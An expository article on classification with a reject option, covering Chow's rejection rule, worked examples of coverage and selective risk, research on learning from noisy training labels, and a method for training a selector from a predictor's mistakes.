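# Rejecting uninformative inputs at prediction time, and why training on noisy labels is not enough

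## Inputs that carry no answer, and the option to reject them

Classification with a reject option, or selective classification, is the branch of machine learning that studies models that can decline to answer. An ordinary classifier labels every input, even when nobody could work out the label from that input. A classifier with a reject option can leave such inputs to a person or to a second measurement. The idea goes back to a 1957 paper in which the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should refuse to read one. He published a sequel in 1970.

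The option to reject an input matters most where a large share of inputs carries little or no information about the answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data*, give finance and healthcare as the main examples, and stress that such inputs appear both in training and at prediction time.

### The vocabulary

An *input*, written $x$, is what a model receives about one case, such as the scan of a letter or a patient's test results. The *label* $y$ is the answer the model should give, from a fixed set that often has only two members. A *classifier* is a function from inputs to labels. A learning procedure builds the classifier from *training data*, which are inputs paired with their labels. People then check the classifier on *test data*, which are inputs the procedure did not use.

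Every input has a *posterior*, the probability of each label given that input. Suppose 100 cases look identical to the model and 90 of them are positive. The posterior of "positive" is then 0.9, and the best any classifier can do is answer "positive" every time and be wrong on ten cases. The *noise rate* at an input is the probability that the observed label differs from the best predictor's answer. It is 0.1 in this example, and with two labels it is always between 0 and 0.5. If both labels are about equally common overall, an input is *uninformative* when its noise rate is at or near 0.5, because no method can then do much better than a coin toss.

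*Label noise* can refer to recording errors or to randomness in the outcome. A recording error makes the recorded label differ from the correct one, whereas a random outcome has no correct label until the event happens. Suppose the noise rate is 0.40. If recording errors are the only cause, a classifier can be right every time, even though its predictions will differ from the recorded labels in 40% of cases. If randomness is the only cause, it will be wrong in 40% of cases. In this section, label noise means randomness in the outcome.

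Rejection splits the model into two functions. The *predictor* $f$ outputs a label. The *selector* $g$ outputs 1 if the prediction is to be used and 0 if the model is to *reject* the input (many papers say "abstain"). Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, a survey of the field, define the two quantities by which researchers judge such a pair. When every error counts the same, they are

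$$\text{coverage} = E[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(X)\neq Y\}\,g(X)\big]}{E[g(X)]}.$$

Coverage is the share of inputs that receive a prediction, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. Neither is very informative alone, since a model can usually achieve a low selective risk by answering almost no inputs. The selector is usually a threshold on a *confidence* score, most often the highest class probability that the classifier outputs.

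### Four reasons why a prediction may be worthless

In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used 12,942 survey items gathered between birth and age nine to predict outcomes including children's grades at age 15. The best entry for grades scored 0.19, where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect prediction. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, then interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed.

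**The outcome is random**, at least given the model's inputs. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy the researchers call Charles, who reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and in the one term that counted he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. No survey at age nine could have recorded any of it. Whether the outcome was random in some deeper sense makes no difference to the prediction.

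**The deciding cause was not measured.** A girl called Lola earned 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04. Her mother was caught up in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after her before school, and her grandparents gave her health insurance and an address in a better school's catchment. A survey could have asked about that network, and this one did not. (Lundberg and colleagues say only that "perhaps" the question would have helped.)

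**The measurement was corrupted.** This was the original problem in Chow's 1957 paper, where bad printing and noisy devices have spoiled the input characters. A four is still a four, but the signal that reaches the machine may fit a nine just as well. Coarse measurement causes a milder version of this problem. Hennessey, one of the girls interviewed, had answered on the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother. That was the lowest of four options, and it grouped her with children whose home lives were probably far less violent.

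**The input is unlike anything in training.** Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that withholds its prediction when a patient is younger than the patients in its training data. Such an input may be informative, but the model hasn't learned from similar cases how to use it.

What separates these cases in practice is whether more data would help. Lundberg and colleagues use a standard identity for squared error, in which $\hat f$ is the learned prediction:

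$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}.$$

The first term is the spread of outcomes among people with identical records, so it does not depend on the number of training cases. If a million more children answered the same questions, the model would get closer to the right average for children with Charles's record, but Charles would still be far from that average. The same is true of Lola. For her, the remedy is a new survey question, which can shrink the first term but tends to increase the second. Even with only two possible answers per item, 12,942 items would allow $2^{12{,}942}$ different records, and nobody can collect data on enough children to learn about them all.

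Much the same is true of a corrupted input. Thousands of other smudged fours will not restore this one, though a second scan might. For the unfamiliar patient, more data may well solve the problem, since records of younger patients would make the next one familiar. But it may not help if younger patients turn out to be unpredictable for one of the other reasons.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling the first term "irreducible" without a qualifier. An error is irreducible only relative to the information somebody has measured, and in their view nobody can know when all the reducible error is gone. This seems right. From inputs and labels alone, a random outcome and a missing cause look the same, because both leave the posterior spread over several labels. A selector can treat them alike, but the person who receives the rejected case should not,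 since ordering another test makes sense if a cause is missing and wastes money if the outcome is random.

Researchers usually sort rejections into two groups. *Ambiguity rejection* is for inputs where the labels overlap, and *novelty rejection* is for inputs far from the training data. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, put overlapping classes and mistaken training labels in the ambiguity group, and shifts in the data and rare objects in the novelty group. Their list covers causes of uncertainty in the model, so it differs slightly from the one above. For example, an input with a mistaken training label may still have a clear answer.

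Corrupted inputs can be either novel or ambiguous. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) counts broken sensors as a source of novelty, which fits when the training data contain no such readings. If smudged characters are common in the training data, however, a model can learn that a certain smudge leaves four and nine about equally likely, and that input is then ambiguous.

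An input can also deserve rejection because the predictor is poor. Hendrickx and colleagues give the example of a straight-line classifier in a problem whose true boundary is curved. It will fail in some regions however much data it gets, even though the inputs there are informative. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, formally separate uninformative inputs from poor predictors by bounding how far a selective classifier falls short of an ideal one with a sum of five terms. Only one term, Bayes noise, comes from inputs whose label even the best possible classifier cannot predict with certainty. The other four cover a predictor that is too simple, a score that ranks inputs badly, too little data, and a remainder for imperfect optimisation and shifts in the data. A high rejection rate is therefore not by itself evidence that the inputs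 were uninformative.

Some prediction problems seem to consist mostly of such inputs. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* tried to predict age at death from basic social and demographic facts, and its best algorithm scored 0.013 on the same scale from 0 to 1. Most of that algorithm's predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. But an average over everybody can hide a minority whose records are informative. The selector is meant to find that minority, and it needs a rule for deciding which inputs to reject.

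### Chow's rule

Take two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, and let $p$ be the posterior probability of $+1$ at some input. A correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1, and a rejection costs $d$. There are three things to do with the input:

- answer $+1$, at an expected cost of $1-p$;
- answer $-1$, at an expected cost of $p$;
- reject, at a cost of $d$ for certain.

The better of the two answers is the likelier label, and its expected cost is $1-\max(p,1-p)$. Predicting is therefore worth it when $1-\max(p,1-p)\le d$, or

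$$\max(p,\,1-p)\;\ge\;1-d.$$

This is Chow's rule, under which a model predicts only if the most likely label has a probability of at least $1-d$. The expected loss over all inputs is the average of the expected losses at each input, so minimizing the loss at every input also minimizes it overall. When the most likely label has a probability of exactly $1-d$, predicting and rejecting have the same expected loss, so either will do.

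With $d=0.2$, the model answers $+1$ when $p$ is at least 0.8, answers $-1$ when $p$ is at most 0.2, and rejects everything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this case to point out that the rule doesn't require the exact value of $p$. The model gives the same answer whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96, so it only has to learn which side of each threshold $p$ lies on, which is easier than learning the posterior itself.

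Chow's 1957 paper has a slightly more general version, with a cost $w_m$ for a misreading, $w_r$ for a rejection and $w_c$ for a correct reading. The likeliest character must then have a posterior of at least

$$\beta = \frac{w_m-w_r}{w_m-w_c},$$

which becomes $1-d$ when the costs are 1, $d$ and 0. The 1970 paper works with $t=1-\beta$, the rejection cost on a normalised scale, and notes that with two classes the machine never rejects anything once $t$ exceeds one half. The reason is simple: the likelier of two labels always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a guess costs at most 0.5 on average.

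Choosing $d$ requires weighing a rejection against an error, and the two may be measured in different units, such as a doctor's hour and a missed diagnosis. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, study two alternatives that avoid this choice. One maximizes coverage subject to a limit on selective risk, and the other minimizes selective risk at a fixed coverage. They prove that these and the original formulation with $d$ lead to the same kind of solution, differing only in how the threshold is set: use the best predictor, accept inputs whose expected error is below the threshold, reject those above it, and, if necessary, decide at random for those exactly on it.

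### A worked example

Suppose half of all inputs have a noise rate of 0.10, the other half have a noise rate of 0.40, and the predictor gives the most likely label for every input. If it answers everything, it is right 90% of the time on the cleaner half and 60% on the noisier half, for an overall accuracy of 75%. If the selector rejects the noisier half, accuracy on the answered inputs rises to 90% and coverage drops to 50%.

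The likeliest label has a probability of 0.90 in the cleaner half and 0.60 in the noisier half, so Chow's rule gives:

| Cost of rejecting, $d$ | Inputs that get a prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | none | 0% | undefined |
| from 0.10 to just under 0.40 | the cleaner half | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.40 or more | all | 100% | 0.25 |

At $d=0.2$, for example, answering everything costs 0.25 per input on average and rejecting everything costs 0.20. Answering only the cleaner half costs $0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0.2=0.15$.

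Accuracy rises from 75% to 90%, but the selector also rejects inputs that the predictor would have gotten right. Out of 100 inputs it rejects 50, giving up 30 correct answers to avoid 20 errors. Chow noted in 1970 that some rejected characters are ones the machine would have read correctly. At a noise rate of 0.40, the inputs are still somewhat informative, and whether to reject them depends on the rejection penalty $d$. At 0.50, the choice would depend little, if at all, on $d$, because rejection would be better for any $d$ below one half.

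Chow's "error rate" is easy to misread in the older papers because it counts errors as a share of all inputs, including the rejected ones. When the noisier half is rejected in this example, the error rate is 0.05 and the selective risk is 0.10.

Franc and colleagues need random acceptance to meet intermediate targets. Reaching 75% coverage requires accepting the cleaner half and a random half of the noisier inputs, for a selective risk of $(0.05+0.10)/0.75=0.20$. If the selective risk can be no higher than 0.15, the classifier can accept one noisier input in five, for 60% coverage.

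The 1970 paper also contains a less expected result. If the posteriors are exact, one can compute the error rate without seeing a single label, just by watching how the share of rejected inputs $R$ falls as the threshold $t$ rises:

$$E(t) = -\int_0^t s\,dR(s).$$

In the example, $R$ drops by 0.5 at $t=0.10$ and by another 0.5 at $t=0.40$. The error rate with no rejections is therefore $0.10\times0.5+0.40\times0.5=0.25$, as before.

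Exact posteriors are hard to obtain. Chow admitted in 1957 that realistic noise statistics are difficult to get, and a posterior learned from incorrect labels can put the threshold in the wrong place. The example also requires a selector that can tell the two halves apart. Real data don't mark which inputs are informative, even in training, so Zhang and colleagues have to infer this from the predictor's mistakes.

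## Why research on noisy labels stops at training, and what changes when it cannot

In research on noisy labels, label noise nearly always means that a person or program recorded the wrong label for part of the training data. Every input still has a correct label, and the aim is to train a classifier that gives the correct label for new inputs. Most of this research therefore doesn't require knowing which inputs are informative.

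Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, give the example of a disease and an imperfect diagnostic test. The input is what the doctor knows about the patient, the correct label is whether the patient has the disease, and the recorded label is the test result. The error rate that matters is the one for predicting whether the next patient has the disease. The *flip rate* is the probability that the recorded label differs from the correct one. Unlike the noise rate, it excludes randomness in the outcome itself.

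Flipped labels have many sources. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions programs that label web images by nearby keywords, weak models that guess the labels, annotators without the right expertise, and careless or malicious contributors. These errors all arise during data collection, before anyone uses the model.

### How researchers build the tests

In the usual experiment, researchers take a dataset with trusted labels, flip some of the training labels and leave the test labels unchanged. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) does this with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images each. It flips a chosen proportion of the training labels, excluding 5,000 images whose correct labels it uses to help with training.

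*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) uses one fixed file of flipped labels for each setting, so every method trains on the same mistakes. Its main measure is test accuracy, which does not account for rejected inputs. It reports this accuracy both at the best point in training and as an average over the last ten passes through the data. A large gap between the two suggests that the model first learned the real pattern and then memorized the wrong labels.

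Larger benchmarks follow the same plan. Jiang and colleagues compare 18 methods for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The noise is in the devices' training data, and each of the six datasets has a separate test set. Besides artificially flipped labels, they use labels from paid human annotators and a million clothing photographs labeled from the text on shopping sites. But they report that most work still relies on artificial flips for its main experiments.

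Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) test ten methods on seven medical image datasets in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. They find that the methods help much less when the noise is heavy or comes from real clinics. They define label noise as errors in the labels of training samples only. To produce realistic errors, they even train a network on the test set and use its predictions to choose plausible wrong labels, which makes sense only if the test labels are correct. They also describe an earlier method, QMix, that separates mislabelled images from images of poor quality. This is close to identifying uninformative inputs, but QMix uses the distinction to train a better predictor.

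Islam, Kristiadi and Milani come closer still in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (June 2026). They blur images, add speckle or delete entries from tables, and then have a pool of classifiers label the damaged versions. In one example, similar to those in Chow's work on printed characters, speckle closes the open top of a handwritten 4 until it looks like a 9. They built 90 settings this way. Two popular methods, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed in ways that did not appear when a similar amount of noise came from unreliable labellers. So it matters whether a label is wrong because the input was hard to read or because the labeller was unreliable. However, they damage the inputs in order to produce wrong labels for training.

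Some studies don't assume a clean test set. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) models the test data as a mixture of clean and noisy samples. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) criticizes most earlier work for trying to make models more robust without examining whether wrong labels undermine the test results themselves. Even CIFAR-10 contains some wrong labels, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so "clean" is relative. But these exceptions all concern mistakes in test labels, and none covers test inputs that nobody could have labeled correctly.

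Zhang and colleagues say they were the first to study robustness to label noise at prediction time. That looks fair for the literature on noisy labels, where more recent benchmarks still focus mostly on training. But rejecting unclear inputs at prediction time is an older idea, since Chow's machine was already rejecting smudged characters in 1957.

### Why it is reasonable to stop at training

A model in use receives an input and no label, so a process that corrupts only labels cannot affect what it receives. If recording errors are the only problem, every new input is as informative as it would have been with perfect records, and rejecting it would throw away a good answer. It therefore makes sense to correct for the errors in training and then predict on every input. Good theory also shows that this correction can work.

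Let $p$ again be the posterior probability that the correct label is $+1$, and let $\tilde p$ be the probability that the *recorded* label is $+1$. The *transition matrix* $T$ connects the two. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an input with the correct label $j$ has the recorded label $i$. Suppose a test misses 30% of sick patients and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones. With "sick" first and "healthy" second,

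$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.1\\ 0.3 & 0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}\tilde p\\ 1-\tilde p\end{pmatrix}=T\begin{pmatrix}p\\ 1-p\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tilde p = 0.1+0.6\,p.$$

A patient who is sick with probability 0.6 tests positive with probability 0.46. A classifier trained on the test results will therefore call this patient healthy, although sickness is more likely. Anyone who knows the matrix can recover 0.6 with the inverse formula $p=(\tilde p-0.1)/0.6$. This works only if the flip rate depends on nothing about the patient except the correct label. Researchers call this class-dependent noise and very often assume it.

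Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, build the same correction into training. A learning procedure adjusts a model to lower its *loss*, a penalty $\ell(t,y)$ for the output $t$ when the label is $y$. They replace it with

$$\tilde\ell(t,y)=\frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y)-\rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1}},$$

where $\rho_{+1}$ is the flip rate of correct positives (0.3 in the example) and $\rho_{-1}$ that of correct negatives (0.1). Averaged over the flips, the new loss equals the loss on the correct label.

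In the example, suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and the model correctly calls a sick patient sick. There is a 70% chance that the patient is recorded as sick, which gives a corrected loss of $-0.3/0.6=-0.5$, and a 30% chance that the patient is wrongly recorded as healthy, which gives $0.7/0.6\approx1.17$. The average is 0, the loss for a correct answer. If the model had called the patient healthy, the two corrected losses would be 1.5 and about $-0.17$, and their average would be 1, the loss for an error.

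As the sum of the two flip rates approaches 1, the correction's denominator approaches zero. The corrected losses then become very large, both positive and negative, and it takes much more data for them to average out.

Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler method, which weights errors differently depending on the recorded label. With these flip rates, an error on a recorded positive gets a weight of 0.6 and an error on a recorded negative gets 0.4, because a patient recorded as "healthy" may well be sick. The weight is a single number, so in practice one can tune it without knowing the flip rates. On an artificial dataset, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. As is usual in this research, they flipped only the training labels and measured accuracy against the clean distribution.

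### When the flips do no lasting harm

Sometimes there is nothing to correct. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, ask when the best classifier for the recorded labels is also the best for the correct ones. The simplest case is uniform flipping, where each label flips with the same probability $\rho$. Then

$$\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2\rho)\,(p-\tfrac12).$$

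When $\rho$ is below one half, $1-2\rho$ is positive, so $\tilde p$ lies on the same side of one half as $p$. At a flip rate of 0.3, a posterior of 0.9 falls to 0.66 and one of 0.2 rises to 0.38, but neither crosses one half. Given enough data, a method that learns to predict the recorded labels as well as possible therefore does the same for the correct labels.

Lee and Barber have a way of putting this that makes it more surprising. Flipping labels at rate $\rho$ has the same effect as replacing a share $2\rho$ of them with coin tosses, because a coin toss gives the right label half the time. So a flip rate of 0.3 means that 60% of the training labels are pure chance, and the best boundary between the classes still doesn't move. (It is the boundary at one half that stays put; a rejection threshold lies elsewhere, and flips do shift it.)

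The error rate is recoverable too. If $\tilde R$ is the error rate against recorded labels and $R$ the rate against correct ones, then

$$R=\frac{\tilde R-\rho}{1-2\rho}.$$

Cannings and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation. The data have two overlapping classes, one making up 90% of cases, and the best possible classifier is wrong 7.0% of the time. If 30% of the test labels were flipped, that classifier would appear to be wrong 32.8% of the time. They trained three methods on flipped labels, scored them on 1,000 test cases with correct labels, and repeated this 1,000 times. Two of the methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, were relatively robust to the flips, particularly when the training set was large.

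The third, linear discriminant analysis, did not recover, no matter how much data it had. It estimates how common each class is and where its centre lies, and flipped labels distort both estimates. In the simulation, 34% of cases are labelled as the rare class instead of the true 10%, and about four in five of those cases belong to the other class. The resulting boundary is parallel to the correct one but shifted. This problem disappears when the two classes are equally common.

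The flip rate may also depend on the input. The best classifier again stays the same if, at each input, both correct labels have the same flip rate and that rate is below one half. But training on noisy labels takes more data to reach the same accuracy. For nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the most similar training cases, uniform flips at rate $\rho$ multiply the main part of the excess error due to chance by $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, which is 6.25 at a flip rate of 0.3 and 25 at 0.4.

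### A good average and an unlucky patient

All these guarantees are about averages. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) look at what happens to individuals. They took five clinical datasets of 3,456 to 62,916 cases each and treated the labels as correct. Then they flipped 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels and none of the negative ones. They trained logistic regression and a neural network on 80% of each dataset, either ignoring the flips or using the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues.

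Their main measure is *regret*. A prediction counts as regretful if the recorded label gives a false idea of whether the prediction is right. It may look right and be wrong, which they call *overreliance*, or look wrong and be right. These are their figures for logistic regression on the mortality data, where the error rate compares predictions with the correct labels of the training cases:

| Positives flipped | Error, flips ignored | Error, loss corrected | Regret, either way | Overreliance, flips ignored | Overreliance, loss corrected |
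|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 23.2% | 19.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 19.5% | 17.3% | 5.8% |

At the highest noise level, the correction cuts the error rate from 33.2% to 19.4%, but regret stays at 19.5%. The other four datasets show the same pattern.

The constant regret follows almost directly from the definition of regret, so it doesn't count against the correction. With two labels, a flipped label makes a correct prediction look wrong and a wrong one look correct, so it causes one misjudgement whatever the model predicts. About half of the mortality cases seem to be positive, so flipping 40% of those labels gives a regret of about 20%. Nagaraj and colleagues prove more generally that the expected regret at a case equals the probability that its label was flipped, so no way of training on those labels could have lowered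 it.

The overreliance figures are more informative because the model affects them. With the corrected loss, predictions that look right but are wrong fall from 17.3% to 5.8%, and most of the remaining misjudgements are correct answers that look like mistakes. A doctor would much prefer this kind of misjudgement, though it may still lead people to distrust a good model.

Only positive labels were flipped, so anyone with a recorded negative might actually be positive. Even with 5% of positives flipped, this group makes up 52.2% of the mortality cases. A hospital that knows the flip rate therefore knows how many records are wrong, but very little about which ones.

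The error that remains after correction is more relevant to uninformative inputs. In the table, the corrected loss gives error rates of 19.0%, 19.1% and 19.4% as the noise grows eightfold, so the correction removes nearly all the error that the flipped labels added. The remaining error, about 19%, must come from something else, such as random outcomes, unmeasured causes or a model that is too simple. Better handling of the recorded labels won't reduce it much.

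Nagaraj and colleagues also reject inputs, using a score they call *ambiguity*. Given the flip rates, a program draws a plausible set of flips, undoes them to get one possible clean dataset, and trains a model on it. It repeats this many times. The ambiguity of a case is the share of these models whose prediction differs from the label that the same draw assigns to the case. By default, the program keeps only draws in which the share of flips is within 10% of what the flip rates imply, because an unusual draw would distort the score when there are few models.

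On one of the shock datasets with 20% label noise, rejecting 40% of cases by ambiguity gave 6.6% lower selective error and 5.9% lower selective regret than rejecting the same share by the model's ordinary predicted probability. The ambiguity score also works for cleaning training data. With 40% noise, dropping the most ambiguous 20% of training cases reduced test error by 14.9% compared with a baseline.

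These gains depend on a correct model of the noise and an easily obtained label for each new case, which are often missing. The researchers knew the noise model because they flipped the labels themselves, and they suggest assuming a higher flip rate when in doubt. Each new case needs a label because ambiguity is measured by comparing the prediction with a recorded label. A rapid test might supply one, but a future outcome, such as death within a year, has no label when the prediction is made.

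A variant avoids the second requirement by measuring only how often the imagined models disagree with the final model. Nagaraj and colleagues used it on 992 experiments searching for stretches of DNA that regulate genes, and they took the flip rates from the experiments' significance tests. Skipping 20% of the experiments raised the share of successful ones by 10.7% compared with ordinary confidence. This variant is an exception to the usual pattern because it uses noisy training labels to reject inputs at prediction time, but the doubt it measures is about which past labels were wrong.

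### Rejection as a tool for training

Corrections like these need an estimate of the transition matrix from the noisy data. The standard method looks for *anchor points*, inputs that certainly belong to a given class. If an image is certainly a cat, the probabilities of its recorded labels are the "cat" column of the matrix. In practice, the method trains a model on the recorded labels, finds the image with the highest estimated probability of "cat", and uses the model's label probabilities for that image as an estimate of that column.

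The whole column then depends on how accurate the model is at a single input. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that such estimates improve slowly. In the worst case, the error shrinks like $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, $d$ is the number of input features and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the probabilities vary. With ten features and $\alpha=1$, halving this error takes about 4,000 times as much data.

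Their alternative uses a reject option. For each class, they train a selector that accepts a small group of inputs, chosen so that as many as possible have that class as their recorded label. The selector must accept at least a minimum share $\gamma$ of the inputs, since otherwise it could accept only a handful that have the label by chance. They then count the recorded labels among the accepted inputs. If the "cat" selector accepts 200 images, of which 150 have the recorded label "cat", 40 "dog" and 10 "horse", the estimated column is 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05.

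A count over many inputs is much steadier than a probability at one. de Juan and colleagues prove that the error is at most of the order of

$$\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\gamma n}},$$

where the bias comes from accepted inputs that are not really cats. The second term doesn't depend on the number of features, and four times as much data halves it. Lowering $\gamma$ makes the accepted group purer but also smaller, so the bias falls and the chance error rises. On a dataset of letters and one of handwritten digits, the new estimates kept improving as the data grew, in step with an estimator that started from the true matrix. The anchor-point method stopped improving. The main drawbacks are that every class needs its own selector and that rare classes may give poor estimates.

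This is selective classification in the full technical sense, but its selectors don't determine when the classifier should decline to predict. The "cat" selector, for example, rejects even a clear photograph of a dog. The selectors are no longer needed once the matrix is ready, and the finished classifier can label every input it receives.

### What changes when uninformative inputs arrive in use

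Now suppose nobody made any recording errors. For 80% of inputs, both in training and in use, the label is a coin toss. For the other 20%, the noise rate is 0.05. This is close to the situation Zhang and colleagues have in mind, and none of the repairs above helps with it.

Training on such data is harder but possible, since coin tosses favour neither label. The difficulty comes afterwards, in telling good predictors from worse ones. The best predictor is right on half of the uninformative inputs and 95% of the informative ones, for an overall accuracy of $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.95=59\%$. A much worse predictor, right on only 75% of the informative inputs, still has an overall accuracy of 55%. The 20-point difference on informative inputs shrinks to 4 points overall, and on a test set of 1,000 inputs chance alone can easily move an accuracy by a point or two.

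Accuracy on all inputs is therefore a poor target. It hides most of the difference between a good predictor and a bad one, and it does not reward abstaining on inputs whose labels are random. With a perfect selector, the first predictor would have a coverage of 20% and a selective risk of 0.05, but a benchmark that reports only test accuracy would still show 59%.

There are two functions to learn, a predictor and a selector, and only the predictor has labels. Zhang and colleagues assume that the process that generates the data includes a correct selector.

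We can learn more about that selector from the predictor's mistakes than from its correct predictions. Out of 100 inputs in this example, the best predictor gets 59 right, 40 of them by luck, so a correct prediction is only weak evidence that the input was informative. Of the 41 errors, 40 fall on uninformative inputs. It therefore makes sense to train a selector from the predictor's mistakes, provided the predictor is already decent.

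Some tools for noisy labels could make it harder to train a selector. Co-Teaching, for instance, trains two networks that pass each other the examples with the smallest loss, on the theory that a label that is hard to fit is probably wrong. When uninformative inputs have random labels, this will tend to remove them from the training set. The predictor may well benefit, but the selector is left with few examples of the inputs it has to recognize, and such inputs will appear again in use. A deep network that keeps all the examples can instead memorize the random labels and then make confident predictions where there is no pattern, a weakness that Zhang and colleagues stress.

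### Wrong records and random outcomes

Whether to correct the labels or reject the inputs depends on why the labels look noisy. Suppose 60% of a large group of identical inputs have a positive label. If recording errors alone explain the other 40%, the model should always predict. If the outcome is random, the model should reject these inputs whenever the penalty for rejecting is less than 0.4 times the penalty for a wrong prediction.

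Annotation errors and random outcomes can produce the same data, so the flip rate has to come from outside the data or from an assumption. Suppose an analyst assumes that 30% of the labels were flipped, when the labels are correct and the outcome is random. The correction turns a label probability of 0.6 into $(0.6-0.3)/(1-0.6)=0.75$. With a rejection cost of 0.3, the model will predict on inputs that it should reject, and 40% of those predictions will be wrong. The correction is appropriate for annotation errors, but it makes the model overconfident when the outcome itself is random.

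The source of the noise also affects how to interpret test results. Suppose a model disagrees with 34% of the test labels. If 30% of the labels were flipped uniformly at random, the model's true error rate is $(0.34-0.30)/0.4=10\%$. If the labels are accurate records of random outcomes, its true error rate is 34%, which is also the rate users will experience.

Estimating the flip rate from the data requires a further assumption, which may not hold. The method of de Juan and colleagues needs groups of inputs that almost certainly belong to one class. If the clearest cases are positive only 80% of the time, no such group exists. The bound in their theorem then includes a bias that more data doesn't remove, and the estimated flip rate may include some of the randomness in the outcome as if it were recording error. This seems a serious worry for problems where most inputs are uninformative.

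A better check is to relabel a sample of cases with a more reliable method, such as a biopsy in place of a quick test. If the new labels often differ from the originals, many of the original labels were wrong. If they nearly always match, and similar patients still have different labels, the remaining noise comes from the outcomes themselves or from causes that nobody recorded.

Some inputs are both mislabeled and hard to read. The speckled 4 that looks like a 9 has a correct label, so recording it as "9" is an annotation error that somebody should fix. But fixing the label doesn't make the next speckled 4 easier to read, and a model may still have to reject it at prediction time.

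Annotators can also make the records look *less* random than the outcomes are. Cannings and colleagues show that imperfect labels can improve a classifier when, near the decision boundary, the recorded label is more likely than the true one to match the best prediction. If a doctor always records the more likely diagnosis, for example, patients whose true condition splits 60 to 40 all get the same label. A predictor learns the best prediction faster from these records, but a selector that relies on them would have no basis for rejecting these patients, even though the prediction will be wrong for four in ten.

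## Training a selector from the predictor's mistakes

Since the selector has no labels of its own, Zhang and colleagues train it on the predictor's record of correct and incorrect predictions. The selector learns to accept the kinds of inputs the predictor usually gets right and to reject the kinds it often gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues posted the method as a preprint in 2023 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

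The paper has a model of how the noise arises, a loss for training the selector, two theorems and an algorithm for neural networks. The loss is closer to Chow's rule than the paper suggests, and the theorems don't cover the algorithm.

### A coin that sometimes replaces the label

In the model, a share $\alpha$ of inputs is informative and the rest are uninformative. Every input has a best label $f^*(x)$. A hidden variable $z$ then decides whether the data show that label or the result of a fair coin toss:

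$$y=\begin{cases} f^*(x) & \text{if } z=1\\ \text{a fair coin toss} & \text{if } z=0\end{cases}
\qquad
P(z=1\mid x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12+\lambda(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is informative}\\ \tfrac12-\lambda(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is uninformative.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is a number above some minimum $\bar\lambda>0$ and no larger than one half. Suppose it is 0.3 everywhere. Out of 100 informative inputs, about 80 show their best label and 20 get a coin toss. Half of the tosses happen to land on the best label anyway, so only 10 labels differ from it. Out of 100 uninformative inputs, 80 get a coin toss and 40 labels differ. In general, the noise rate is half the probability of a coin toss:

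$$\frac14-\frac{\lambda(x)}{2}\ \text{ for informative inputs},\qquad \frac14+\frac{\lambda(x)}{2}\ \text{ for uninformative ones.}$$

With $\lambda=0.3$ these rates are 0.10 and 0.40, the same as in the worked example for Chow's rule. With $\lambda=0.5$, the labels of informative inputs have no noise and those of uninformative inputs are pure chance.

The minimum $\bar\lambda$ is the noise gap. Every informative input has a noise rate below $\frac14-\frac{\bar\lambda}{2}$, and every uninformative one has a rate above $\frac14+\frac{\bar\lambda}{2}$. This gap is the only real restriction in the model. As Zhang and colleagues point out, if $\lambda(x)$ could be any number from 0 to one half, the model could reproduce any pattern of noise rates up to one half.

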